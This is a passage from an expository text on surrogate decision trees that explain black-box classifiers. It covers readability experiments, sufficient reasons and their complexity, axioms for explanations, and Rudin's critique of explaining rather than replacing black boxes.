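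In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) varied tree size from 3 to 11 leaves, using trees that sorted animals into classes such as mammals and birds. They recruited 69 data-mining researchers, computer science students and other IT specialists, of whom 52 answered all 98 questions.

| Task | Average time per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
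| Classify an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Say which features would have to change for the animal to get another class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Check a statement against the tree | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Find the unusual property of a minority within a class, such as birds that don't fly | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

The participants rated trees with more leaves as harder to understand, with a correlation of 0.97 across eleven trees. But their answering speed depended more on the depth of the leaf they needed. In the classification task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons, though it did not lead to more mistakes. A large tree can therefore be easy to use for someone who only has to follow a short path.

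An auditor looking for odd behaviour, however, has to search the whole tree, as participants did in the last task. They made the most mistakes on that task, even though the trees were tiny. Experts got 89% of the answers right and students 64%.

Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their results to much larger trees. The exact copies of the credit classifiers above have at least 136 leaves, over twelve times as many as the largest tree in the experiment. The participants also already knew the subject, because the trees classified animals by their true classes, whereas the reader of a surrogate may have no idea what to expect from f. A tree is not always the best format, either. In a 2011 experiment that Piltaver and colleagues summarise, business students did better with decision tables than with trees or rules.

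*Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites a suggested limit of five to nine conditions on what people can grasp in one explanation. When the maximum depth of the paper's ordinary classification trees rose from 4 to 20, their explanations far exceeded that limit and the trees became less accurate.

A tree can be too small to be useful as an explanation. *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization* (2019) gives the example of a tree that classifies mushrooms only by whether they have an odour. A second tree, which applies an average of 6.1 tests to each input, takes longer to read but shows which combinations of features lead to each class.

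People without technical training may struggle with much smaller trees. *EUCA* (2021) showed lay participants several kinds of explanation, including a tree with two features and two levels. One participant called trees "the most logical one", but another found the tree "more like a program in process" and did not want it on the first screen. A third only wanted to see their own position on a branch. Highlighting one path is easy and makes the size of the rest of the tree less important, at least for a person with a single case.

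Researchers can also choose a tree's size by testing how well readers understand it. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used trees to teach people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further tests. Comprehension varied with the characteristics of the tree, so they trained a model to predict it and used the predictions to select trees. In a second set of experiments, on Crohn's disease, selecting trees this way significantly improved both understanding and classification. However, their readers were learning to do the task themselves rather than to predict a black box's output.

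### Richer tests

One way to shrink a tree is to combine several conditions in each test. In the majority example, a single m-of-n test replaces five tests, but the reader then has to understand a more complicated test. A 3-of-5 test, for instance, can succeed in 16 ways. Renard and colleagues argue that practitioners find it hard to remember all the combinations and even harder to interpret a failed test.

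Renard and colleagues' remedy, the Concept Tree, allows m-of-n tests only within a group of related variables. In the economic data, one node might combine several measures of the labour market but could not mix them with interest rates. The researchers compared the fidelity of these trees with that of TREPAN trees, capping the number of conditions in a test at one, three or five.

| Conditions per test | TREPAN | Groups defined by experts | Groups defined by correlation |
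|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 65% | 71% |
| Up to 3 | 72% | 76% | 75% |
| Up to 5 | 71% | 73% | 71% |

Fidelity varied by two to nine points between the test sets, so the table does not establish which method is best. It does show that TREPAN gained nothing from richer tests on these data. Renard and colleagues used expert judgement to assess readability, so it is still unclear whether ordinary readers would find the grouped tests easier.

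*Literati* (2026) makes tests on a single feature more flexible by replacing the usual threshold with a function of that feature, whose complexity the user can limit. At the lowest setting, the result is an ordinary tree. At the next setting, a tree with 25 leaves was as accurate on the training data as an ordinary tree with 35 on one dataset, and a tree with 20 leaves was as accurate as an ordinary tree with 40 on another. The trees were trained on true labels, not the outputs of a black box. Each test still uses only one feature, so such tests would help little with the diagonal, where f compares two.

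Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead soften the thresholds. They convert each local tree into a small neural network in which an input close to a threshold goes partly down both branches, then adjust all the tests together to match f. The average R² was higher than with ordinary local trees on all eight of their datasets. It rose from 0.40 to 0.52 on the wine data and from 0.56 to 0.92 on a diabetes dataset. They argue that a reader can still trace a path through the tree. However, every leaf now contributes to the output, so one path no longer fully explains it. On images of handwritten digits, the explanations also varied more from run to run, with an average similarity of 0.82 instead of 0.96.

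### Separate trees for separate regions

In the diagonal example, each strip could be a region with its own one-test tree. In experiments, Poyiadzi and colleagues found that the local tree needed for a good fit got smaller as they shrank the area around the chosen input. But a tree fitted to a smaller area gives less information about f elsewhere.

Covering the whole feature space with regional trees brings the complexity back. If the regions don't overlap, the trees and the rule for choosing between them together amount to one large tree. A reader saves effort only if they care about a few regions and can easily tell which one a case belongs to.

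Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019), in *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore use regions that experts already recognise. They worked with specialists to divide data on intensive-care patients by severity of illness and type of care unit. Doctors do not expect the same rules to apply to all these patients. An intensive-care specialist who looked at the trees could connect them to his own categories of patients and suggested another way to divide the patients.

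### Training the black box to suit a tree

Wu and colleagues also change the black box itself. A neural network normally learns by reducing its prediction error. Their method, called tree regularisation, adds a penalty for being hard to approximate, so that the network minimises

prediction error + λ · (average path length)

The average path length is the mean number of tests an input passes through in a tree fitted to the network's outputs. The developer sets λ, the penalty per test. When each region of the input space has its own tree, the penalty concentrates on the regions with the longest paths. If it summed the path lengths of all regions, training could lower the total by making the network trivial in the easy regions while leaving it complicated in the others.

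Training a network requires knowing how a small change in its weights would affect the penalty, and fitting a tree does not show this. Wu and colleagues therefore train a small extra network for each region to estimate the path length from the weights. On the intensive-care data, one pass of ordinary training took 2.4 seconds, while each update of five such estimators took about 46 seconds, though developers can choose how often to update them.

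On a toy problem with sparse, noisy training data, the regional penalty shortened the average path from 17.9 tests to 8.2. It also raised accuracy on new data from 83.0% to 93.1%, because it stopped the network from fitting noise. A penalty on one global tree shortened the path further, to 6.3 tests, but accuracy was 84.5%. If the penalty's weight λ is too high, the network becomes too simple and loses accuracy.

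Across six real datasets, the trees agreed with their networks on between 87.6% and 91.0% of examples. This range reflects differences between datasets and doesn't show how much the penalty increased fidelity. A higher λ would bring agreement closer to 100%, but Wu and colleagues consider perfect fidelity undesirable because the network would then have learned nothing that the tree could not express.

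A developer can use this method, but an auditor who receives a finished black box cannot. The tree explains a simpler network than ordinary training would have produced. That explanation is still useful if the hospital or bank then uses the simpler network.

### Text and images

A single feature of an image or a text, such as the brightness of one pixel, means almost nothing to a reader. Because the same object can appear anywhere in an image, a tree that tests individual pixels would also have to be enormous. A tree can instead test concepts that people have names for, such as whether a photograph contains wheels or a reviewer complains about the price. A person or another model first labels every input with these concepts, and the tree learner then treats the labels as ordinary features.

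The choice of concepts limits fidelity however large the tree is, as the missing guarantor column did in the loan example. If two reviews have the same value for every recorded concept, no tree can tell them apart, even when f classifies them differently. Adding concepts may separate them, but each new concept takes work to record and may be recorded wrongly. If someone overlooks a complaint about the price, the review goes down the wrong branch even if the tree describes f perfectly.

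*Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) avoids the recording by extracting concepts from inside an image classifier. For an experiment with readers, it used 15 concepts and a tree depth of 10. A tree that deep can have up to 1,023 tests, although any one image passes through at most ten. The extracted concepts have no names, so someone still has to work out what each one represents. The method also needs access to the network's internal activity, which a true black box does not provide.

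Two recent surrogates for language models that classify text also replace single words with larger units, though neither is a tree. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025) trains a surrogate on a language model's classifications, using typical sentences, called prototypes, as concepts, and reports that it needs relatively few training examples. *LAMP* (2025) derives features from the language model's own explanations and fits a local linear model to its outputs. The evaluation included film reviews, hate speech and clinical cases with different diagnoses. A surrogate tree could use either kind of unit in its splits, and the same limit on fidelity would apply.

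## Reading reasons for single decisions off the tree

An applicant who asks why f approved or rejected them needs only one path of the tree. For example, applicant (1, 0, 1) has an income and a guarantor but no collateral. The loan tree tests a, b and c and approves the application. Anyone else with the same three values reaches the same leaf, so these values guarantee approval by T, even if the bank recorded many more features.

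A set of an input's feature values is a sufficient reason for its class if every possible input with those values gets the same class. The values tested on an input's path through T always form a sufficient reason for T's output, as Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) state formally in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. Several tests on one numerical feature combine into a range. If a path requires an income above 21.5 and then an income of at most 40, the reason contains "income between 21.5 and 40".

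### Tests that a path doesn't need

Read literally, the path for (1, 0, 1) gives an income, a guarantor and a lack of collateral as the reasons for the approval. But the lack of collateral did not help the applicant, since T would also have approved them with collateral. The values a = 1 and c = 1 are a sufficient reason, and b = 0 is on the path only because the tree tests b before c.

Izza and colleagues take a tree of the same shape from a textbook, which predicts whether someone will read or skip an online post. The person skips long posts and reads short ones that start a new thread. If a short post is a follow-up, they read it only if they know the author. The path for a short follow-up by a known author has three tests, but "short" and "known author" are enough to predict that the person will read it.

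A simple procedure removes such tests:

1. Fix every feature on the path at the input's value. All other features are free, meaning that they may take any value.
2. Free one of the fixed features.
3. Go through the tree from the root. At a test on a fixed feature, follow the branch that matches its value. At a test on a free feature, follow every branch.
4. If this leads to a leaf with a different class, fix the feature again. Otherwise, leave it free.
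5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other features on the path. The features that are still fixed at the end form the reason.

For the applicant (1, 0, 1), it goes like this:

| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Can the search reach "reject"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b = 0, c = 1 | yes, through a = 0 | fix a again |
| b | a = 1, c = 1 | no | leave b free |
| c | a = 1 | yes, through b = 0 and c = 0 | fix c again |

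The procedure takes polynomial time because it runs one search per feature on the path, and each search takes time proportional to the size of the tree. One pass over the features is enough, because freeing more features can only make more leaves reachable, so a feature that had to stay fixed earlier still has to stay fixed at the end. The resulting reason is irreducible, meaning that removing any value would break the guarantee. *On Explaining Decision Trees* (2020) reports that linear time is enough to check only whether a path has an unnecessary test.

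Unnecessary tests are very common. Izza and colleagues found them in most of the example trees they collected from textbooks and surveys. In published trees from programs that search for optimal sparse trees, they found that between 55% and 75% of the paths contained at least one. One of these trees, for tic-tac-toe positions, has a path that tests five squares, although an X in both right-hand corners is enough for the prediction. In some trees for larger datasets, the unnecessary features outnumbered the necessary ones by more than seven to one.

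A better learner cannot always avoid this redundancy. Suppose a bank rejects anyone with at least one of ten warning signs. In any tree that matches this rule exactly, some path must test all ten, because the tree can approve an applicant only after ruling out every sign. An applicant whose only warning sign is the last one on that path goes through all ten tests, even though that sign alone is a sufficient reason for rejection. Izza and colleagues prove that this happens for any number of features, even in the smallest exact tree. A small surrogate may therefore still give needlessly long reasons unless someone shortens them.

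An input can also have several irreducible reasons. The tree approves the applicant (1, 1, 1) after testing a and b, so the procedure returns "income and collateral". "Income and guarantor" is also sufficient, but the procedure cannot find it because c is not on the path. It can find this reason if it starts with all features fixed instead of only those on the path.

Izza and colleagues prefer reasons drawn from the path, because other reasons give little insight into why the tree reached that leaf. This makes sense when the tree makes the decisions. But in a surrogate, the order of the tests comes from the learning algorithm and need not reflect anything in f, so it seems better to search all the features for reasons.

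### The shortest reason

An irreducible reason is not necessarily the shortest one. For example, the loan tree T rejects the applicant (0, 0, 0). If the procedure starts with all three features fixed and frees a first, it can leave a free, because T rejects anyone who has neither collateral nor a guarantor. It then has to keep b and c fixed, and it returns the reason "no collateral and no guarantor". It would find the shorter reason "no income" if it freed b and c before a, but with many features there are far too many orders to try.

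Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree's output has a sufficient reason with at most k features. (A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and also in NP.) They give a reduction from a problem about graphs, but a short proof can use the hitting sets from the section on smallest trees:

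1. Take any list of sets of features. For each set, define one input in which the features in the set are 0 and all others are 1.
2. Build a tree that rejects exactly these inputs and approves everything else. It needs at most one test per feature for each set, so it stays small.
3. Ask why the tree approves the input in which every feature is 1. A reason consists of some features fixed at 1, and it must rule out every rejected input.
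4. Fixing a feature at 1 rules out a rejected input exactly when the feature is in that input's set. A sufficient reason is therefore a hitting set, and the shortest reason is the smallest hitting set, which is NP-hard to find.

For example, with the sets {p, q} and {q, r}, the tree rejects (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0). The shortest reason for approving (1, 1, 1) is q = 1. If the removal procedure frees q first, it returns the longer reason p = 1 and r = 1 instead.

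Finding the smallest change that would reverse T's decision is much easier. For each leaf with the other class, one counts the features on its path whose values differ from the input's, then picks the leaf with the lowest count. For the approved applicant (1, 0, 1), one change is enough, the loss of either the income or the guarantor. Barceló and colleagues show that this problem can be solved in polynomial time for trees but is NP-complete for neural networks.

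Even the shortest sufficient reason may be too long to be useful. One remedy is to accept a set of values as a reason if the tree gives the same decision for at least a share δ of the inputs with those values. The loan tree approves three of the four possible applicants who have an income, so having an income is a reason for approval at δ = 0.75. This share counts all possible inputs equally, and the share among real applicants may be quite different.

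Relaxing the guarantee makes the search harder. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* that finding the shortest such reason is still NP-hard for any fixed δ. When the user can choose δ, even an irreducible reason cannot be found in polynomial time unless P = NP.

The removal procedure fails because freeing one feature can lower the share while freeing several raises it again. An example from Arenas and colleagues amounts to a tree that rejects an input when exactly two of its three features equal 1, and so approves (1, 1, 1). Freeing any one feature of that input lowers the share of approvals to 50%, but freeing all three gives 62.5%. At δ = 0.6, the procedure would therefore keep all three features although none is needed. Monotone trees do not have this problem, and the loan tree is monotone, so irreducible reasons of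 this kind are easy to find for it.

Even a roughly shortest reason is hard to find in the worst case. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, proves that if SAT has no quasi-polynomial algorithm, no polynomial-time algorithm can always tell two extreme cases apart. To illustrate the scale, with 10,000 features the algorithm would have to distinguish a decision for which ten features give a 75% guarantee from one for which no set of fewer than 9,990 features gives even 25%. Arenas and colleagues found, however, that SAT solvers could handle practical instances. For most uses, an irreducible reason with a full guarantee is probably good enough, and it is quick to compute.

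### Reasons for the black box

All the reasons so far are reasons for T. Looking for sufficient reasons for f directly would remove the need for a surrogate, but they are hard to check. Confirming that an income and a guarantor always lead to approval requires running f on every possible input with those values, just as proving that f never approves anyone requires running it on every possible input.

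Amgoud and colleagues cite a proof that checking a sufficient reason over the whole feature space is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a counterexample that an algorithm can verify in polynomial time. The co-NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and a polynomial-time algorithm for one of them would also solve SAT in polynomial time. Barceló and colleagues show that the check is co-NP-complete for neural networks with several layers, even when all the weights are known. For a decision tree, step 3 of the removal procedure performs this check in polynomial time.

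Checking a reason against D alone is also easy. It takes O(mn) time to search the m inputs for one that has the values in the reason but a different class. To find an irreducible reason, one starts with all n values of the input being explained and tries to remove each in turn. This takes O(mn²) time, the same bound as for building a tree with Boolean features. Neither procedure requires a tree or further queries.

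Reasons valid only on D can contradict each other. In the zoo dataset from the section on ID3, every animal that gives milk is a mammal, so "milk" is a valid reason on D for classifying the antelope as a mammal. Every animal with feathers is a bird, so "feathers" is a valid reason on D for classifying the crow as a bird. No animal in the dataset has both features, but some inputs in the feature space do. If both reasons held for f everywhere, f would have to classify such an input as both a mammal and a bird.

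### Why no method has every desirable property

Amgoud and colleagues ask which properties a method for explaining f from a dataset can have at the same time. They call these properties axioms. Apart from the requirement that an explanation consist of the input's own feature values, four of them matter most here:

- *Success:* every input in D gets at least one explanation.
- *Coherence:* no possible input satisfies two explanations for different classes.
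- *Irreducibility:* explanations contain nothing superfluous. If one removes any value, what remains also fits some input in D with a different class.
- *Completeness:* the method leaves out no reason that is valid on D.

Success, coherence and irreducibility cannot all hold. Three inputs with two features and three classes are enough to prove it:

| Input | x | y | Output of f |
|---|---|---|---|
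| 1 | 0 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | C |

Suppose some method has all three properties.

1. Its explanations must be valid on D. If an explanation of one input also fitted an input with a different class, that second input would satisfy it as well as its own explanation, which exists by success. Coherence forbids this.
2. The explanation of input 1 can use x = 0, y = 1 or both. The value x = 0 is not enough, because input 3 has it too. The value y = 1 is enough, so adding x = 0 would be superfluous. By irreducibility, the explanation is y = 1.
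3. In the same way, the explanation of input 2 must be x = 1.
4. The possible input (1, 1) satisfies both explanations, one for A and one for B, so the method is not coherent after all.

Coherence and completeness are incompatible for the same reason, since a complete method has to return both y = 1 and x = 1.

The conflict arises because D does not contain (1, 1). Reasons that hold over the whole feature space are always coherent, because an input that satisfied reasons for two different classes would have to belong to both. Amgoud and colleagues therefore build, in polynomial time, a surrogate tree that agrees with f on all of D, and use reasons that hold for the tree over the whole feature space.

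On the three inputs above, splitting on either x or y gains 0.918 bits, so a learner that breaks ties alphabetically tests x first. If x = 1, the resulting tree T outputs B. If x = 0, it tests y and outputs A for y = 1 and C for y = 0. The explanation of input 2 is therefore x = 1, and that of input 1 is x = 0 and y = 1. The condition x = 0 is unnecessary on D, but the explanation must include it because T assigns (1, 1) to class B. If the learner had tested y first, the tree would assign (1, 1) to class A, and input 2 would have the longer explanation.

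The tree thus achieves coherence by choosing a class for (1, 1), about which D contains no information. A method can avoid such a choice by always giving all of an input's feature values as the explanation, but that is not useful to the reader. Amgoud and colleagues prove that for any coherent set of valid explanations that covers D, even one produced without a surrogate, there is a surrogate function for which all the explanations are sufficient reasons. This function assigns the class of each explanation to every possible input that satisfies it. Coherence ensures that no input gets two classes, and inputs that satisfy no explanation can have any class.

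Amgoud and colleagues would give up irreducibility, so an explanation may contain superfluous values. They would keep success, because legislators have recognised a right to an explanation, and coherence, because explanations should not be wrong. Some earlier methods instead left some inputs without an explanation or allowed explanations to conflict. A superfluous value seems the least harmful of these defects, as long as the explanation stays short enough to read.

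### The antelope and the crow

Amgoud and colleagues also propose a coherent method that needs no surrogate tree. It takes all the reasons valid on D and discards any that conflict with a valid reason for another class. They call the rest irrefutable. A complete description of an input never conflicts with another valid reason, so every input keeps at least one explanation, though not always a short one.

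For the antelope, this method gives an explanation that uses 14 of the 16 features: it has hair, teeth, a backbone, a tail and four legs, gives milk, breathes, is at least the size of a cat, has no feathers, lays no eggs, does not fly, does not live in water, is not a predator and is not venomous. Removing any one of these creates a conflict. The explanation is long because the 101 animals are a tiny sample of a feature space with at least 65,536 possible inputs. In such a small sample, many short combinations of values happen to occur in only one class, and the antelope's explanation has to exclude every such combination from the other classes.

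The ID3 tree tests milk at the root, so its explanation for the antelope is "milk". For the crow it is "no milk, feathers". The "no milk" condition is unnecessary on D, but it prevents the conflict with the antelope's explanation.

| Method | Success | Coherence | Irreducibility | Completeness | Explanation of the antelope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible reasons on D | yes | no | yes | no | milk |
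| All reasons on D | yes | no | no | yes | milk, and every valid longer version |
| Irrefutable reasons | yes | yes | no | no | 14 feature values |
| Surrogate tree | yes | yes | no | no | milk |

The tree's short explanation, "milk", applies to half of the feature space, including many animals that nobody has observed, such as those with both milk and feathers. T classifies all of them as mammals, but Amgoud and colleagues assumed only that f classifies the 101 real animals correctly. If f would classify a feathered animal that gives milk as a bird, then "milk" is a sufficient reason for T but not for f. The 14-feature explanation could also fail for f outside D, but it applies to only a handful of possible animals.

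If T matches f on every input in D, a sufficient reason for T also holds for f on D. A pruned tree may not match f on all of D. If pruning leaves the loan tree with only the test on income, "has an income" becomes a sufficient reason for T to approve, but f rejects the applicant (1, 0, 0), who is in D and has an income.

T can also miss sufficient reasons that f has. In an example from Amgoud and colleagues, inputs are pairs (x, y), f depends only on y, and D contains (0, 0) and (0, 1). T puts (0, 0) in one class and the other three possible inputs in the other, so it matches f on D. For f, y = 0 is a sufficient reason for the class of (0, 0), but for T the reason must also include x = 0.

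The reasons may also change when D grows. In the XOR example, a tree trained on (0, 0) and (0, 1) tests only y, so "y = 0" is a sufficient reason for it to reject (0, 0). Once D also contains (1, 0), which f approves, the learner builds a new tree in which the reason for rejecting (0, 0) is "x = 0 and y = 0", even though f and its decision on (0, 0) have not changed.

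## Whether agreement with a black box explains it

The reasons in the previous section are reasons for T's decisions. Readers of a surrogate tree usually want to know what f relies on, and the argument that takes them there has two premises and a conclusion:

1. T gives the same class as f on most inputs.
2. Classifiers that give the same class on most inputs rely on the same features.
3. Therefore, the tests in T show what f relies on.

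In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues write that a tree that approximates the model well "mirrors the computation performed by the blackbox model".

Anyone who can run both models can check premise 1. For premise 2, say that a classifier relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes the class of at least one possible input. Two classifiers that agree on every possible input then rely on the same features, because they are the same function. If they disagree on even one input, they can rely on different features. Suppose f approves only applicants who meet all ten of a bank's yes-or-no conditions. A tree that rejects everyone matches f on 1,023 of the 1,024 possible inputs, a fidelity of 99.9%, but f relies on ten features and the tree on none.

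Even complete agreement does not show how f reaches its answers. Vidal and colleagues built exact trees that match a random forest on every input without counting votes as the forest does. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that a model of nature can likewise match a phenomenon on every input and still work in a different way.

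### Two features that always coincide

Premise 2 can also fail when fidelity is 100% on all the available data. Suppose f approves exactly the applicants with a regular income (r). D also records whether an applicant has a payroll account at the bank (p), which f ignores. In D, everyone with a regular income has a payroll account and nobody else does, so the two columns are identical and have the same information gain. A learner that breaks ties alphabetically picks p. The finished tree has one test, on p, and matches f on all of D and on any number of held-out applicants from the same source.

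Four rules fit these data equally well. To tell them apart, an auditor has to run f on the two combinations that D lacks:

| Rule f might follow | Payroll account, no regular income | Regular income, no payroll account |
|---|---|---|
| Approve if p = 1 | approve | reject |
| Approve if r = 1 | reject | approve |
| Approve if both equal 1 | reject | reject |
| Approve if either equals 1 | approve | approve |

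Here f rejects the first applicant and approves the second, so only the rule r = 1 fits both answers. One query would not have been enough, because each answer alone fits two rules.

If f has other inputs, the auditor should repeat the pair of queries with different values for them. If two queries differ in only one feature and f classifies them differently, f relies on that feature. If the class stays the same, the feature makes no difference for that applicant but may matter for another. Sometimes D already contains a pair that shows f relies on a feature. In the loan table from the first section, the applicants (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1) differ only in the guarantor, and f classifies them differently, so f relies on the guarantor.

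Two features can match throughout D by chance. If p and r match for 98% of all applicants, they still have a 36% chance of matching for all of 50 randomly chosen applicants.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) builds images from four tiles so that each tile alone is enough to determine the label. At least four classifiers therefore fit the training data perfectly, each relying on a different tile. The paper's method finds a set of models that focus on different parts of the image.

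Bastani and colleagues found something similar in a pole-balancing controller. In theory, the controller's action should not depend on the cart's position, but the tree they extracted tests it. The simulation always started from a similar place, so position and velocity were strongly correlated and the controller could use either. They used the tree to answer questions about the controller, including one about this dependence, and the answers matched the controller's own behaviour when they checked. They warn that the controller may do badly from a different starting position.

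Researchers can't change one feature of an image by typing in a new value. Oh and Jin discuss a model that might detect disease on X-rays from the way technicians position sick patients. X-rays of sick patients in the position used for healthy ones would show whether it does, but ordinary data may contain none. A researcher could add signs of disease to an image without changing the posture, or find a ward that positions every patient the same way. Oh and Jin also describe a 2021 study in which DeGrave, Janizek and Lee swapped the markers that show left and right on chest X-rays. This changed a network's output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. At new hospitals, where the markers no longer correlated with the diagnosis, the networks lost about half their performance.

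### Explaining the model or the data

These tests require running f on inputs that seldom or never occur, and whether f's behaviour on such inputs matters is debatable. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) compares a model with a second version in which the researchers had suppressed the dependence on sex. The two made the same predictions on 98.5% of the data, but an attribution method that runs models on unrealistic inputs gave sex no importance in the second version. The paper calls such a result problematic, because two models that behave the same on the data have the same bias.

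*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the answer depends on the reader's purpose. It compares two versions of Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its features by revealing the features one at a time and averaging over all orders. In the payroll example, suppose half of all applicants have both a regular income and a payroll account, and approval counts as 1. An applicant with both scores 1 and the average is 0.5, so Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 among the features.

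- The interventional version fills in unrevealed features independently of the revealed ones. It gives the whole 0.5 to income.
- The observational version fills them in from applicants who share the revealed values. It gives 0.25 to income and 0.25 to the payroll account.

A rejected applicant needs the interventional version, since opening a payroll account would not change f's decision. In the paper's experiment on loan data, interventional values were also the better guide to changing the model's prediction. On biological data, where the aim was to find the real causes of an outcome, observational values recovered more of the true features from a model that used only a few.

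A surrogate tree trained only on realistic inputs is closer to the observational version, but it doesn't share the credit between the two features. It tests one and leaves out the other.

### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should use models they can read for decisions with serious consequences, instead of explaining black boxes. Rudin first argues that an explanation that matched f completely would be equal to f, making f unnecessary, and that any other explanation is wrong for some inputs. If a surrogate agrees with f 90% of the time, it misdescribes one decision in ten, and a person who cannot tell whether their own decision is one of those has little reason to trust either model.

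Rudin considers it a second and more important problem that a surrogate may match f's predictions almost exactly while using completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Most models of this kind use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a fairly accurate surrogate could contain the rule "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black." The rule would match many of the model's predictions but wrongly describe how the model makes them.

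According to Rudin, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake. It fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and a linear model may use race to make up for curves it cannot fit. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS depends on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history. Even then, scores could still differ between races, and one can measure that difference directly from f's outputs, without a surrogate.

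The remaining objections are practical:

- An explanation may leave out too much. A heat map of where an image classifier looks can be almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute".
- A judge cannot easily combine an opaque score with other facts. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.
- Complicated models invite clerical errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If 1% of entries are wrong, independently of each other, about 73% of forms contain at least one error.
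- Someone looking for faults now has two models to check.

Rudin proposes instead training a readable model from the start. The program CORELS produced a three-rule model for the same task. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model's true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS.

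CORELS learned these rules from actual arrests, so they could replace COMPAS but do not explain it. Two classifiers that are both 70% accurate can disagree on as many as 60% of cases.

Rudin also suggests two possible laws. One would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well. The other, weaker one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

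### The weaker claim

Defenders of surrogates mostly accept that a surrogate does not reproduce f's reasoning, but they deny that it has to. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists do not demand strict truth from their models either, and use deliberate distortions called idealisations, such as ignoring air resistance when calculating how a stone falls. The comparison is limited, because a physicist knows that the calculation omits air resistance and can judge when that matters, while someone reading a tree can learn from its fidelity score how often it disagrees with f, but not what it has left out.

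Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that explanations can give doctors a functional understanding of a system. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would respond to changes in its input, and one by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heat maps than with the black box alone. They also cite contrary evidence. In one study, teams of people and AI did worse with explanations than without, and in another, people trusted a system about as much with empty explanations as with real ones. The radiology study tested heat maps rather than trees, so it supports surrogate trees only indirectly.

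Even if Rudin's objection holds, we can still claim that T summarises f's behaviour over a stated distribution. In the payroll example, f approves applicants with a payroll account and rejects the others, as long as the applicants come from the same source as D. A bank could use this to forecast how many loans f will approve next month, but not to advise an applicant or to predict what f will do once people start moving their salaries to other banks. Poyiadzi and colleagues use the term "coverage" for the region a surrogate is meant to describe, and treat it as a property to report alongside fidelity and complexity.

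Rudin proposes nearly the same wording, "summaries of predictions", instead of "explanations". The two sides therefore disagree more about whether a summary is good enough for decisions about someone's liberty or health than about what a surrogate is.

*Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* goes further and argues that a very simple surrogate lets non-experts understand how a model works globally by highlighting the most relevant features and their effects. In the payroll example, however, the tree highlights a feature that is highly relevant to predicting f but has no effect on f.

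*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) describes surrogates for a neural network that marks essays. Across three essay prompts and two aspects of writing, random forests fitted to the network's marks reached an R² of 0.81 to 0.95 on new essays. The paper takes the patterns in the forests to describe only the part of the network's behaviour that the forests capture. Small linear formulas did not reproduce the marks adequately. The random forests did, but they need an explanation method of their own.

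### When a readable model can take over

Rudin's proposal helps only people who can choose the model. A defendant, a rejected applicant or an outside auditor has to deal with the f already in use. In engineering, f may be a simulation of a physical system, and a faster model trained on its runs still needs the simulation to supply them. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) warns, however, that equally accurate surrogates can give entirely conflicting explanations of the same system.

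For people who can choose between a black box and a readable model, the evidence depends on the kind of data. Rudin reports that on tabular data with meaningful features, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once the data has been carefully prepared. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team correct errors in the data, which improved the results more than changing the algorithm did. Rudin had not yet found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box.

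In their 2026 survey, Vidal and Ferry likewise observe that many real prediction tasks have several models that perform nearly identically but rely on different features. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. It lets a developer choose a simpler model without losing accuracy, but it also undermines premise 2, since models that perform similarly often use different features.

Results from earlier sections are mixed. C4.5's trees were less accurate than Craven and Shavlik's neural networks, while the pruned trees of Vidal and colleagues were almost as accurate as the small random forests they came from. These results are all for tabular data, so they do not show that a small tree could mark essays or read X-rays. A developer who has the true labels for a particular table can train a small tree on them and compare its accuracy with f's.

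### What a tree revealed about a diabetes model

A surrogate can be useful even if premise 2 is false, because it can suggest what to test. The diabetes tree of Bastani and colleagues contained the odd subtree described earlier, in which a fungal nail infection or one of several other diagnoses lowered the predicted risk of patients over 50 with high cholesterol. They followed it up in several ways:

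- They looked for the effect outside the tree and found it, at a statistically significant level, both in the random forest and in the patients' records.
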